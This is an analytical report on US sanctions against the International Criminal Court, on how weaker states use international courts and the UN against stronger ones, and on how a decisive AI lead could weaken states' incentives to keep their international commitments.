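President Bill Clinton signed the Rome Statute in 2000, but President George W. Bush told the UN in May 2002 that the United States would not join. The American Service-Members' Protection Act, enacted that August, limited cooperation with the ICC. It also authorized the president to use "all means necessary and appropriate" to free Americans held by the court, so critics nicknamed it the Hague Invasion Act.

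The United States also used its veto in June 2002 to block the renewal of the UN mission in Bosnia. The Security Council then gave peacekeepers from states that had not joined the ICC a year's exemption from the court, and renewed the exemption once. In 2004 the United States gave up seeking another renewal after photographs of American soldiers abusing Iraqi prisoners had cost it support.

The United States also asked governments to sign bilateral agreements not to hand Americans to the ICC. About 100 did so, and in 2003 the United States suspended military aid to 35 ICC members that had not signed. The political scientist Judith Kelley found that governments that valued the ICC and the rule of law were more likely to refuse. American commanders complained that they were losing contacts with Latin American officers because of the cuts, and in 2008 Congress repealed the restriction on military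 aid because it was hurting the US armed forces.

In 2017 the ICC's prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, asked the court's judges to let her investigate crimes in Afghanistan, a member since 2003. The suspects included American soldiers and CIA officers accused of torture. The United States revoked her visa in April 2019, and a week later the judges refused her request, partly because they expected little cooperation. The appeals judges reversed that decision in March 2020. In June Trump issued an order allowing sanctions. The order cited the Afghanistan investigation, according to the law firm Thompson Hine. In September his administration sanctioned Bensouda and a colleague.

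Biden lifted the sanctions in April 2021. Five months later the new prosecutor, Karim Khan, said he would concentrate on crimes by the Taliban and Islamic State and give the American part of the inquiry lower priority. He cited limited resources, which was plausible, but the decision also spared the ICC a conflict it was likely to lose.

In February 2025, less than three months after the warrant for Netanyahu, Trump issued a new order, Executive Order 14203. By October 2026 the United States had used it to sanction 13 ICC officials, including ten judges, two deputy prosecutors and the former chief prosecutor, according to Human Rights First (2026). The United States also sanctioned three Palestinian human rights groups and a UN expert. One of the sanctioned judges, Nicolas Guillou of France, told *Le Monde* that American companies had closed his accounts and that Expedia had cancelled his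 booking at a hotel in his own country.

The sanctions also disrupted the 2026 assembly of the ICC's members. The members had planned to meet at the UN in New York but moved the assembly to The Hague, partly because sanctioned officials and some delegates could not easily enter the United States, according to the ICC's *Twenty-fifth session of the Assembly of States Parties* (2026).

### How the sanctions of 9 October 2026 work

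On 9 October 2026 the United States put the ICC itself on its sanctions list. *US hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions* (Lee, 2026) quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio as saying, "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC." He added that allies should join in and that the United States would otherwise dismantle the ICC "piece by piece".

The listing freezes any property the ICC has in the United States or in the hands of Americans. It also forbids Americans to do business with the court without a Treasury licence. Violators can go to prison for up to twenty years, according to DAWN (2026), an advocacy group suing over the order.

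Legal 500's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2026) describes four licences that the Treasury issued on the same day. Licence 13 lets the ICC's ordinary business, including members' contributions, salaries, insurance and utilities, continue until 7 April 2027. The others cover telecommunications, cloud services and office software, pension payments, and certain transactions for detainees. The software licence has no end date, according to *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026), in which the Russian state outlet Sputnik summarises a Dutch newspaper report.

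The State Department said the 180 days were meant to give ICC members time to show progress on American concerns, according to Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026). The licences therefore set a negotiating deadline as well as guard against disruption. The Treasury can withdraw them at any time.

An ICC official estimated that, at the start of 2025, more than 90 per cent of the court's work depended directly or indirectly on American companies. James Patrick Sexton, who cites the figure in the Asser Institute's *US sanctions against the ICC* (2026), says the court can hardly end this dependence but has since reduced it. Late in 2025, for example, it decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German product.

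European companies may stop serving the ICC as well, even where American law doesn't clearly require it. Suppose a Dutch bank earns €1 million a year from the ICC's accounts and would lose €2 billion if the United States cut it off from dollars. If keeping the ICC as a customer carries a 1 per cent risk of that, the expected loss is €20 million. The bank will close the accounts unless doing so would cost it more than €19 million in other ways.

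### The judges' lawsuit and the EU's blocking law

Three of the sanctioned judges are suing in the United States to overturn their own sanctions and the executive order, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*. The order relies on the same 1977 emergency statute that Trump used for his tariffs. The judges probably face a harder task than the toy company did, because the statute expressly lets a president block foreigners' property.

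American plaintiffs have a stronger argument because the order can stop them from advising the ICC or sending it evidence, which they regard as protected speech. In July 2025 a federal judge in Maine barred the government from enforcing the order against two American human rights advocates. DAWN brought a similar suit in New York a year later. Such rulings protect Americans who work with the ICC but do not reopen the court's bank accounts.

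The EU could respond with its Blocking Statute, a 1996 regulation that forbids European companies from complying with listed foreign sanctions. It also lets those companies recover damages and denies the sanctions any effect in European courts. The list covers only American measures on Cuba and Iran, but the European Commission can add others. Slovenia raised the need for a European response in June 2025, and Spain's prime minister called for using the statute in May 2026. *The Clock Is Ticking* (Reboul 2026) urges the Commission to act before the licence runs out.

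The EU's blocking statute may not work as its supporters hope. When the EU extended it to America's Iran sanctions in 2018, many large European companies left Iran anyway. Al-Haq's *Defending Justice* (2025), which favours using the statute to protect the ICC, concedes that governments have applied it little and inconsistently. Al-Haq later came under American sanctions. Sexton expects most companies to prefer a European fine to losing access to the American financial system. For the statute to sway the Dutch bank in the example, the fine would have to exceed €19 million and the bank would have to believe that its government would impose it.

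The law could still give a company with no American business a legal reason to resist pressure from its bank or insurer. On 9 November the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, called the law a last resort, and the Commission gave no date for using it, according to EconoTimes' *EU Seeks to Keep ICC Operating* (2026).

On 7 December the ICC's members unanimously agreed to form a contact group of up to eleven states to negotiate with non-members, according to van den Berg's *ICC states adopt resolution for trying to mitigate or delay US sanctions* (2026). They did not adopt American demands to limit the ICC's power to investigate political and military leaders. DAWN wants the prosecutor to charge Trump and Rubio with obstructing justice. Article 70 of the Rome Statute makes it a crime for people of any nationality to intimidate ICC officials or retaliate against them, with a maximum sentence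 of five years. The charge would therefore have a legal basis, but it would make a compromise before April much less likely.

### Why the United States attacked the ICC

The United States has sought exemptions from the ICC for more than twenty years, which suggests that it sees the court as a risk. In December 2025 an American official told Reuters that the administration feared the ICC might pursue Trump and his senior officials after they left office in 2029. The United States wanted the court's members to amend the Rome Statute to rule this out. This is roughly what one would expect if leaders worried more about personal liability than about harm to their country's reputation.

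Protecting Israel explains the timing better, though. The inquiry into Americans in Afghanistan had been largely dormant since 2021, while the new order came soon after the warrant for Netanyahu. Sanctions did little harm to the United States, so even a small risk of prosecution could make them seem worthwhile.

Fear of the ICC has had less visible effect on American military operations. The United States raided Caracas even though war crimes committed there would fall within the ICC's jurisdiction. The clearest changes have been in the ICC's own conduct. Its prosecutor set aside the American part of the Afghanistan inquiry after the first US sanctions. Putin and Netanyahu have had to give up some trips, but neither has stood trial.

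International courts have tried leaders of weaker countries, usually after they lost power at home. Serbia handed over Slobodan Milošević in 2001, the year after his fall, while it was seeking American aid. The Philippines arrested its former president Rodrigo Duterte in March 2025, after he had fallen out with his successor's family, and flew him to The Hague the same day. No outside government could put comparable pressure on Washington or Moscow, so a trial would depend on a successor who wanted one. A 2020 Russian law gives former presidents immunity for life. The American Service-Members' Protection Act of 2002 forbids the U.S. government to extradite any American to the International Criminal Court, so even a willing president might first need Congress to change the law.

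## How weaker states use law against stronger ones

The International Criminal Court's prosecutor decides whom to charge, so a small country can't count on that court to act against a stronger one. The small country can sue the stronger state itself, but it needs a court or tribunal that the stronger state has already accepted, often decades earlier and for other reasons, or one that the stronger state can't block. If it wins, it takes the ruling to foreign governments, legislators, companies, voters and others who can withhold their support.

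| Route | What the stronger state must have done | Is the result binding? | Who has used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice | Accepted it and not yet withdrawn | Yes | Nicaragua |
| Arbitration under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea | Joined the convention | Yes | The Philippines, the Netherlands |
| Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice | Nothing, since a majority in the General Assembly can ask for one | No | Mauritius, Vanuatu |

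A ruling can help the winner even if the loser ignores it. Suppose a small country and a powerful neighbour both claim a gas field. A company could earn $600 million from the field under a licence from the small country, and drilling would cost $400 million. If the company gives the small country's claim a 50 per cent chance of being valid, its expected revenue is $300 million, so it stays away. A ruling for the small country raises the expected revenue to $600 million, so the company drills. But if the neighbour's coast guard has a 40 per cent chance of driving the rig away, the expected revenue falls to $360 million and the company stays away.

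### Nicaragua v. United States

In the early 1980s the Reagan administration armed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government. Early in 1984 agents working for the CIA mined Nicaraguan harbours. Nicaragua sued the United States on 9 April. One of its lawyers was Abram Chayes, who had been the State Department's legal adviser during the Cuban Missile Crisis.

The United States expected the case, and three days before Nicaragua filed it, announced that its 1946 acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction no longer covered disputes with Central American countries. But in 1946 it had promised six months' notice before ending its acceptance, and the judges held it to that promise. In November 1984 they ruled that they could hear the case. The United States stopped taking part in January 1985, and that October it gave notice that it was withdrawing from compulsory jurisdiction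 entirely.

The American acceptance also excluded disputes under multilateral treaties unless every treaty member affected by the decision was a party to the case. El Salvador, which the United States claimed to be defending, was not a party, so the judges could not apply the UN Charter. They instead applied the customary rules on force and intervention, along with a 1956 friendship treaty between the United States and Nicaragua.

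In *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), the International Court of Justice rejected the American claim of collective self-defence by twelve votes to three. By the same margin, it held that the United States had unlawfully intervened by training, arming and financing the contras, and had unlawfully used force by mining Nicaragua's harbours and attacking its ports. The American judge, Stephen Schwebel, dissented on all these points but agreed that his country should have warned ships about the mines. The court ordered the United States to stop its violations and pay compensation, but did not hold it responsible for the contras' own abuses.

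Nicaragua took the judgment to the Security Council. In July and October 1986 the United States vetoed resolutions calling for compliance, each of which had eleven votes in favour. The General Assembly then called for compliance by 94 votes to 3, with 47 abstentions.

Nicaragua's case against the United States at the International Court of Justice had little visible effect on American policy. The Senate voted 84–12 against funding the mining of Nicaragua's harbors the day after Nicaragua sued, but senators were angry mainly because they had learned the details from the press rather than the CIA. When the Court ordered an end to the mining that May, the administration said it had already stopped. Two days before the 1986 judgment, the House of Representatives approved $100 million for the contras, and the money became law in October. Americans living in Nicaragua asked a federal court to stop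 the funding because it violated the judgment. An appeals court refused in 1988, partly because Congress had voted for the money after the judgment.

Congress refused further military aid in February 1988. By then the public knew that officials had secretly sold arms to Iran and used some of the profits for the contras, and Central American presidents had agreed on a peace plan. These events explain the vote better than the judgment does, though the judgment gave opponents of the aid another argument.

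Nicaragua asked for billions of dollars in compensation from the United States. In 1990 the Sandinistas lost an election to Violeta Chamorro, whose government needed American aid. American officials pressed her government to drop the claim, and it did so in September 1991. The United States told the Court that it welcomed Nicaragua's decision, according to the International Court of Justice's *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*.

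### The South China Sea award

China claims most of the South China Sea, marking the area on its maps with a "nine-dash line". In 2012 it took control of Scarborough Shoal, a fishing ground off the Philippines, and in January 2013 the Philippines began an arbitration under the law of the sea convention. Members of the convention accept arbitration when they join, but they may exclude disputes about sea boundaries, as China had done in 2006. The Philippines therefore asked the tribunal how much sea a state could claim around the rocks and reefs, whichever state owned them. It did not ask the tribunal to draw a boundary or decide who owned any island.

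Under the convention, an island that can sustain human life generates an economic zone reaching 200 nautical miles, while a bare rock generates only 12 nautical miles of territorial sea. A circle with a 200-mile radius has nearly 280 times the area of one with a 12-mile radius. A reef that lies underwater at high tide normally generates no maritime zone, even if someone builds an airfield on it.

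China refused to take part in the arbitration brought by the Philippines. On 12 July 2016 the five arbitrators unanimously held that China had no historic rights beyond what the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea allows, and that nothing in the Spratly Islands generates an exclusive economic zone. Mischief Reef, where China had built a large artificial island, therefore lay within the Philippines' zone. The arbitrators also found that China had unlawfully obstructed Philippine fishing and oil exploration and destroyed coral reefs.

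China called the award "null and void". The U.S. Pacific Command's *The 2016 South China Sea Arbitral Award* (2026) lists what China has done since. It is a partisan source, but news agencies reported most of the incidents. In June 2024 Chinese personnel boarded Philippine navy boats at Second Thomas Shoal and seriously wounded a sailor. In September 2025 China declared a nature reserve at Scarborough Shoal. It drove fishermen away in March 2026 and put a floating structure with people on it in the lagoon in May. On 24 July, less than two weeks after the award's tenth anniversary, ABC News' *China forces fire water cannon at Philippine ships in South China Sea* (2026) reported another attack on two fisheries vessels.

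The Philippines' use of the award has varied. Rodrigo Duterte, who became president twelve days before the ruling, set it aside because he hoped for Chinese investment. His successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., has publicised Chinese harassment and given American forces access to more bases (Collinson 2026). Although the arbitrators had confirmed the Philippines' rights at Reed Bank, the government suspended oil exploration there in 2022 because it feared a confrontation with China.

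On the anniversary, the Philippines and thirteen other governments called the award "final, legally binding, and definitive" in the *Joint Statement on the Tenth Anniversary* (German Federal Foreign Office, 2026). The European Union (2026) said both sides must fully implement it. But no other member of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, signed the joint statement, and ASEAN has never recognised the award, because its members decide by consensus. Teng-Westergaard (2026), in *Manila Marks a Decade of the South China Sea Ruling*, reports that talks between ASEAN and China on a code of conduct had still not settled which waters the code would cover or whether it would be binding.

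Bautista and Arugay (2026), in *The 2016 South China Sea Arbitration Award Did Not Fail*, accept that China did not comply with the award, but argue that it still matters because it made the convention the main framework for disputes in the region. Indonesia provided some evidence for this in 2020, when it cited the award in a letter to the UN rejecting Chinese claims near its own islands. But a shared legal framework has not kept Philippine fishermen safe. Many people feared that China would build an artificial island at Scarborough Shoal, and it has not done so. The award may have contributed to that restraint, but President Obama had reportedly warned Xi Jinping against building there months before the ruling.

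### Why Russia paid for the Arctic Sunrise

Russia also refused to take part in a case under the law of the sea convention, but it eventually paid. In September 2013 activists from the *Arctic Sunrise*, a Greenpeace ship registered in the Netherlands, tried to climb a Russian oil platform. Russian forces seized the ship and arrested all thirty people aboard. The Netherlands began an arbitration and asked the convention's permanent tribunal in Hamburg for an urgent order. In November the tribunal ordered Russia to release the ship and its crew in exchange for a €3.6 million bond.

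Russia ignored the deadline, but its own courts had begun granting bail, and an amnesty in December let everyone leave. Russia released the ship in 2014. The arbitrators later found the seizure illegal and awarded the Netherlands about €5.4 million. In 2019 Russia paid €2.7 million under a settlement.

The order may have hastened the activists' release, but Russia was also about to host the Winter Olympics and wanted good publicity. The payment is better evidence of the law's influence, because Russia had little other reason to compensate Greenpeace. But the sum was trivial for Russia, and the case did not require it to give up territory or oil. China, by contrast, would have to abandon Mischief Reef to comply fully with the South China Sea award.

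### Advisory opinions on Chagos and the climate

Britain separated the Chagos Islands from Mauritius in 1965, three years before Mauritian independence. It then removed as many as 2,000 inhabitants so that the United States could build a base on the largest island, Diego Garcia. Mauritius could not sue for the islands at the International Court of Justice because Britain's acceptance of jurisdiction excludes disputes with Commonwealth countries.

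Mauritius went to the General Assembly, which voted in 2017 by 94 to 15, with 65 abstentions, to ask the International Court of Justice for its opinion on Britain's separation of the Chagos Islands from Mauritius. In February 2019 the judges answered, by thirteen to one, that Britain must end its administration of the islands as rapidly as possible. Mauritian representatives had agreed to the separation, but Chatham House's *If Trump’s ‘framework’ Greenland agreement relies on creating ‘sovereign’ bases* (2026) explains that the Court did not consider this valid consent, since Britain still ruled Mauritius at the time.

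Britain at first rejected the non-binding opinion, but other institutions began to act on it. The UN's postal agency stopped recognising the territory's stamps, and in 2021 judges in a boundary case between Mauritius and the Maldives treated Mauritian sovereignty as settled. Britain began negotiating in 2022. In May 2025 it signed a treaty to give Mauritius sovereignty and lease back Diego Garcia for at least 99 years, at a cost of at least £120 million a year. Keir Starmer's government argued that international courts might otherwise rule against Britain and endanger the base, according to Anadolu's *British premier seeks to ‘recast’ UK-Mauritius deal over Chagos Islands* (2026).

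This is fairly good evidence of constraint, because Mauritius had no other means of forcing Britain to negotiate. But Mauritius still doesn't have the islands. Trump called the treaty "an act of GREAT STUPIDITY" in January 2026, though his administration had welcomed it, and the British bill to implement the treaty lapsed in May. ABC News' *What to know about the deal by Britain to surrender the Chagos* (2026) quotes Defence Secretary Wes Streeting saying in September that Britain "can't go ahead without American support". In November the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted to "recast" the arrangement, and he and his Mauritian counterpart agreed to work on a shared plan by the end of the year. AllAfrica's *L'offensive parlementaire contre l'accord avec le pays reportée à 2027* (2026) reports that the House of Lords has postponed until 2027 its detailed examination of a bill to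 obstruct the transfer.

The legal route worked on Britain, the weaker of the two powers with an interest in the base, but the United States then blocked the resulting deal. The legal route has also done little for the Chagossians, whom Britain expelled. Human Rights Watch's *Trump Attack on Chagos Island Deal Ignores the Chagossians* (2026) points out that they have never been allowed to return.

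Vanuatu, a Pacific country of about 300,000 people, used the same procedure against every large polluter at once. Law students in the region proposed this in 2019, and in 2023 the General Assembly agreed by consensus to ask the Court what states owe one another on climate change. In July 2025 the judges held unanimously that customary law as well as treaties requires states to prevent significant harm to the climate, and that a state that breaches this duty may owe compensation if the victim can prove a sufficient causal link between the breach and the harm. A state that leaves the Paris Agreement therefore still has duties, and if it does not cooperate with others, it has to show that its own policies meet them.

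Nobody can enforce the opinion directly. It is most likely to have an effect through national courts, some of which had already ordered governments to cut emissions, as the Dutch Supreme Court did in 2019. American judges are unlikely to follow the opinion, since the US Supreme Court would not enforce even the binding judgment in Medellín's case.

### What the General Assembly can do after a veto

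The General Assembly can also respond when a permanent member vetoes a Council resolution. Under a 1950 resolution called Uniting for Peace, it can meet in emergency session within 24 hours if nine members of the Council or a majority of all UN members request it. The veto doesn't apply to the Council's request because it counts as procedural. The Assembly can recommend sanctions or force, but it can't order either.

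The UN General Assembly had its greatest success in 1956, after Britain and France vetoed Security Council resolutions on their attack on Egypt over the Suez Canal. The Assembly called for a ceasefire by 64 votes to 5 and set up a peacekeeping force. The two countries withdrew, largely because the United States refused to support the British pound while the invasion continued. The Assembly has never had comparable help against the United States.

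A 2022 resolution proposed by Liechtenstein requires the General Assembly to debate any Security Council veto within ten working days. A state that casts a veto can therefore expect criticism, though it does not have to change its vote. The Assembly can do more when willing states act on its recommendations. In November 2022 it recommended a register of the damage Russia had done in Ukraine. The Council of Europe opened one the next year, and in December 2025 more than thirty states signed a treaty to create a commission that will decide the claims but will have no power to make Russia pay them.

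### Defending the law without the United States

Most states in the Assembly's majority could not defend themselves against a great power. In 2026 several writers argued that these states, and middle powers such as Germany and Canada, should defend the law together out of self-interest. Just Security's *A Path For Middle Powers and a Rules-Based International Order* concedes the realist point that international law needs power behind it, and proposes that middle powers provide that power through flexible alliances. It warns that a rule weakens each time states fail to object to a breach. It criticises the German government for declining to assess whether the American attacks on Venezuela and Iran were legal.

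Some governments outside the West are already defending international law. Chatham House's *President Trump may disregard international law* (2026) notes that after the Caracas raid, South Africa defended the ban on force with the support of some 125 non-aligned states. It also cites two cases at the International Court of Justice, The Gambia against Myanmar and South Africa against Israel, in which a state sued over harm to people other than its own. Both relied on the Genocide Convention, which obliges every member to prevent genocide and lets members sue one another.

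Others doubt that middle powers can do this alone. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t fall for the middle-power mirage* argues that middle powers had influence in international institutions partly because the United States was committed to those institutions. Larson (2026), in *What Can Middle Powers Do When the Rule-Based International Order is Disrupted?*, sees no workable alternative to American leadership yet and advises middle powers to use their leverage in Washington while they wait for American politics to change. HCSS's *Breakdown of the International Order?* (2026) considers four strategies (preserving the order, building coalitions, balancing between blocs and breaking the system) and prefers coalitions.

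Supporters cite the American retreat over Greenland. Elsa Wyllie, a lawyer interviewed in *International law* (Verbruggen, 2026), concluded that "collective, coordinated pushback still matters". It probably does, but the pushback over Greenland relied more on planned tariffs than on law. Similarly, according to Just Security's essay, Iran's hold on the Strait of Hormuz shows that medium powers have something like a veto. But Iran closed the strait with mines and missiles, so this is evidence that weaker states can have leverage, not that they get it from the law.

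### What limits the strategy

A dominant state can respond to a ruling against it by withdrawing the consent that allowed it to be sued. The United States left compulsory jurisdiction because of the Nicaragua case. In 2005, after losing the case about Mexican prisoners on death row, it left the agreement that had let Mexico sue. In 2018 it announced it was ending a 1955 treaty with Iran, hours after the Court had relied on that treaty to order the United States to ease some sanctions. Each withdrawal made later cases harder to bring. Advisory opinions avoid this problem because they don't require the consent of any state.

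A weaker state can't easily sue a dominant state's allies instead. Since 1954 the International Court of Justice has refused to decide a case if it would first have to rule on the conduct of an absent state that has not consented. If Britain lent its bases for an illegal American bombing campaign and a victim sued Britain, the judges would probably have to rule on the American campaign first.

Taking a case to court can cost a poor country millions of dollars, and the UN fund that helps with the bills is small. A stronger state may also punish the country that sues. In February 2025 Trump ordered a halt to American aid to South Africa, citing its case against Israel as one reason. In December 2017 he threatened to cut aid to countries that voted for a UN General Assembly resolution condemning his recognition of Jerusalem as Israel's capital. The resolution still passed by 128 votes to 9,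 but 35 countries abstained and 21 did not vote.

Selective enforcement also weakens the strategy. Prospect's *How middle powers can build a truly inclusive post-Trump order* (2026) argues that selective application "is no order at all". The United States signed the 2026 statement urging China to obey the South China Sea award, but it has never joined the law of the sea convention or paid Nicaragua reparations. Britain, Germany and Canada also signed, though none had called the Caracas raid illegal. China can point to this record when it asks other Asian governments to stay neutral.

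Many scholars from Africa, Asia and Latin America argue that strong states built international law to serve themselves, which they consider a more basic problem than inconsistency. Their work is known as Third World Approaches to International Law. The legal scholar Antony Anghie traces the idea of sovereignty to Europe's encounters with the peoples it colonised. Nineteenth-century lawyers gave full legal rights only to "civilised" states, which excluded most of the world, but still treated treaties that surrendered land to Europeans as valid.

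Formal equality between states did not end the advantage of stronger ones. In 1966 the International Court of Justice dismissed a case that Ethiopia and Liberia brought against South Africa over its rule in Namibia. The judges split seven to seven, and the court's Australian president cast the deciding vote. In 1974 developing countries used their majority in the General Assembly to adopt, by 120 votes to 6, a charter that let each state set compensation for nationalised foreign property under its own law. Three years later an arbitrator in a dispute between Libya and two American oil companies held that this rule was not customary law, because most industrial countries had not supported it.

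Few of these critics want weaker states to abandon international law. The Indian scholar B. S. Chimni argues that it still gives them some protection, even though it mainly serves the powerful. Marshall goes further in *The limits of powerful states*, claiming that developing states' reliance on the law has become a source of power that can sometimes constrain strong ones. The Chagos opinion partly supports this view. The judges based it on the right of colonies to self-determination, and their main evidence for that right was a 1960 declaration that newly independent countries had helped pass in the General Assembly, with Britain, France and the United States abstaining.

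## What a decisive AI lead would do to the incentives to keep commitments

Weaker states have sometimes been able to hold a dominant state to the law because it needed their markets, bases or support. A state with a decisive AI lead, meaning an advantage in advanced AI large enough to prevail over all other states, might need much less from them. Some authors call such a lead a "decisive strategic advantage", but *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses that term only if the state could also keep its position indefinitely, and describes it as far from clear that this is possible. But rivals may act on the fear of such a lead before any state has one, so it already matters whether they can believe the likely leader's promises.

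### The promises at stake

The most important of these promises is the UN Charter's ban on force. A related customary rule forbids states to coerce one another in matters each may decide for itself, such as its form of government. Most violations of this rule have involved sending soldiers or arming rebels. A state with very capable AI might instead threaten to switch off another country's power grid, or flood the country with messages tailored to each voter. Lawyers disagree about whether persuasion alone can count as coercion.

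The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to appropriate the Moon or any other part of outer space by claiming sovereignty, by occupation or by other means. States have given up little by keeping this promise, since nobody can yet occupy much of the Moon. If AI-run machines could build mines and power stations there, keeping it would mean giving up something valuable. A state could leave the treaty on a year's notice, or stay in and interpret it narrowly. The United States already holds that its companies may own minerals they extract in space, because owning the minerals is not the same as owning the ground.

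No treaty yet limits how far the United States or China may develop AI. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue for November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) imagines a much stricter agreement, in which NATO's members and China cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. Unless the members could shut down one another's data centres, Finke expects the great powers to comply mainly to protect their reputations. Finke would let a member leave on four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a leading data centre has taken.

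### Why nobody may believe the leader

Two states can fail to make a deal that both would prefer to war because one of them would gain by breaking it later. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) used this commitment problem to explain why a declining state might attack a rising one. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) showed that the same mechanism underlies several other causes of war.

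Suppose two states are arguing over resources worth 100, and a war would destroy 20. Each has an even chance of winning, so a war now is worth 40 to each, and both would rather split the resources evenly. But one state will soon have AI that raises its chance of winning to 90 per cent. A war will then be worth 72 to it, so it will accept no less in a negotiation, which leaves at most 28 for the other. If the other state cares mainly about the long run, it does better to fight now for 40, unless it can trust the rising state to respect the even split once it has the AI.

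For patient governments, Powell's condition for war in such a case is

Δ(1 − d) > d,

where Δ is the rise in one state's chance of winning and d is the share of the prize that a war would destroy. Here d is 0.2, so any sudden rise of more than 25 percentage points leads to war. A rise of two points a year would not, because the other state would lose only 1.6 at each step, far less than the 20 that the two save by staying at peace. The speed of the shift therefore matters as much as its size. AI could produce a fast one because, as *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out, a state with a small lead could use its AI to develop even better AI.

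Neither side has to be greedy or misinformed for this to happen. Fearon argued that the declining state fears a later attack less than the peace it will have to accept. In 1914, German leaders feared Russia's growing strength. Russia could have promised not to push too hard in the Balkans, but once Russia was stronger, it would have been tempted to pursue a more aggressive policy, and Austria would have had to tolerate it. Fearon thought such a deal was so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing.

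If a war would destroy half of the prize or more, the condition can't hold, since nobody's chance of winning can rise by more than 100 percentage points. An all-out nuclear war would presumably destroy more than half, so rivals have a strong reason to tolerate even a large shift in power. But Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, suggest that a rival might try a limited attack instead, using cyberweapons or conventional missiles against data centres and chip factories. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* also argues that this makes the risk of war significant. Patell and Guest report that researchers disagree sharply about how likely such an attack is.

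### Which constraints would survive

A decisive AI lead would remove most of the incentive that reciprocity gives a state to keep its commitments. A state that could defeat any attacker would gain little from other states' promises not to attack. It would still want restraint from others on a few things that weak states can easily do, such as filling an orbit with debris. Under a cap on AI training, the incentive from reciprocity would depend on the size of the lead. If the leader broke the cap, its rivals could start training larger models too. That would worry a state seven months ahead, but not one that no rival could catch.

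The threat of military retaliation would disappear only if the leader could also defeat nuclear-armed states. Economic retaliation would probably weaken more slowly, because even a state with the best AI would need to import minerals, machinery and chips until it could produce its own. Soybean exporters would soon have very little influence over the leader, but countries selling goods it can't yet make would keep some.

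A decisive AI lead would weaken the role of reputation in two ways. A state that needs few future agreements has less reason to care whether others trust it, and Patell and Guest think distrust could do negligible harm to a state that had outgrown the international system. Finke adds that a good reputation would be worth more if countries with and without advanced AI kept gaining from trade with each other, which is uncertain. Other governments would also learn less from the leader's record. A state that kept its word while others could punish it may behave differently when they can't, and an aggressive government has good reason to act with restraint until its lead is secure. Patell and Guest still expect distrust to do the state some harm, since it might prefer being an admired source of prosperity to ruling as a tyrant.

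Tribunals could still hear cases wherever the leading state had consented to their jurisdiction. But if foreign governments could no longer back a judgment with retaliation, as the European Union was ready to do over steel, the judgment would mostly serve as an argument that the leading state's own citizens and courts could use.

Domestic institutions would suffer the least direct damage from a lead, because they don't depend on foreign pressure. But Katzke and Futerman warn that an AI capable of defeating other great powers would also give whoever controlled it extreme power at home. A race would make this worse, since the government would have to work quickly and in secret. A general who wants to carry out an illegal strike today needs pilots, analysts and lawyers, any of whom may object. If AI systems did most of their work and obeyed every order, far fewer people would be able to refuse.

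Voters might not do much to enforce commitments either. Patell and Guest doubt that Americans would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the United States seemed to benefit. Domestic courts and officials are therefore the constraints most likely to survive a decisive lead, but only if the government doesn't use the same AI to bypass them.

### When punishment has to wait

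A state that nobody can punish today may still fear punishment after its lead has ended. The earlier condition for keeping a promise compared a one-off gain, G, with a loss of L in every later year. Suppose now that others can impose L only once the lead is over, and that it has a chance p of ending each year. The chance that it has ended by year t is 1 − (1 − p)^t. Multiplying this by δ^t L, the present value of that year's loss, and adding up all the years gives an expected loss of

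L × [δ / (1 − δ) − δ(1 − p) / (1 − δ(1 − p))].

The subtracted fraction is the punishment that the state escapes while it leads. If L is 3 and δ is 0.9, punishment that starts next year is worth 27. The table shows how much of that remains when punishment is delayed, and what a state would do if it could gain 10 from a breach.

| Yearly chance that the lead ends | Expected length of the lead | Expected loss | What the state does |
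|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 5 years | 19.3 | Keeps its promise |
| 10 per cent | 10 years | 14.2 | Keeps its promise |
| 5.6 per cent | 18 years | 10 | Could do either |
| 2 per cent | 50 years | 4.6 | Breaks its promise |

The figures are only illustrative, and the threshold of 18 years depends heavily on G, the gain from the breach. If G were 20, the state would break its promise once it expected to lead for more than four and a half years. If G were more than 27, it would do so even if it expected the lead to end within a year. A decisive lead might well raise G, since it could let a state seize territory while losing few of its own soldiers.

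The calculation also assumes that others remember the breach and still want to punish it when they can. If the chance of this is only 50 per cent, a five-year lead reduces the expected loss to about 9.6, and the state breaks its promise. A government that expects to leave office in two years counts even smaller losses, which fall from 5.13 to 1.4 if the lead has a 20 per cent chance of ending each year.

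Some breaches would prolong the lead. Suppose the leader expects to stay ahead for five years, but could extend this to fifty by sabotaging its rival's data centres. The sabotage lowers the expected loss from 19.3 to 4.6, so the leader now gains by breaking a promise it would otherwise keep. It would therefore have the strongest reason to break the promises that protect its rivals' ability to catch up. It would also have less reason to accept the kind of restraint Ikenberry described, which benefits a state only if it expects to become weaker.

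### How long a lead might last

Most estimates from 2026 put the American lead over China in AI models at a matter of months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long models that anyone can download took to match the earlier scores of the best closed models. On 3 December the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the best downloadable models have lagged by an average of four months since January. When American government evaluators tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, they found a larger gap of about eight months (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*).

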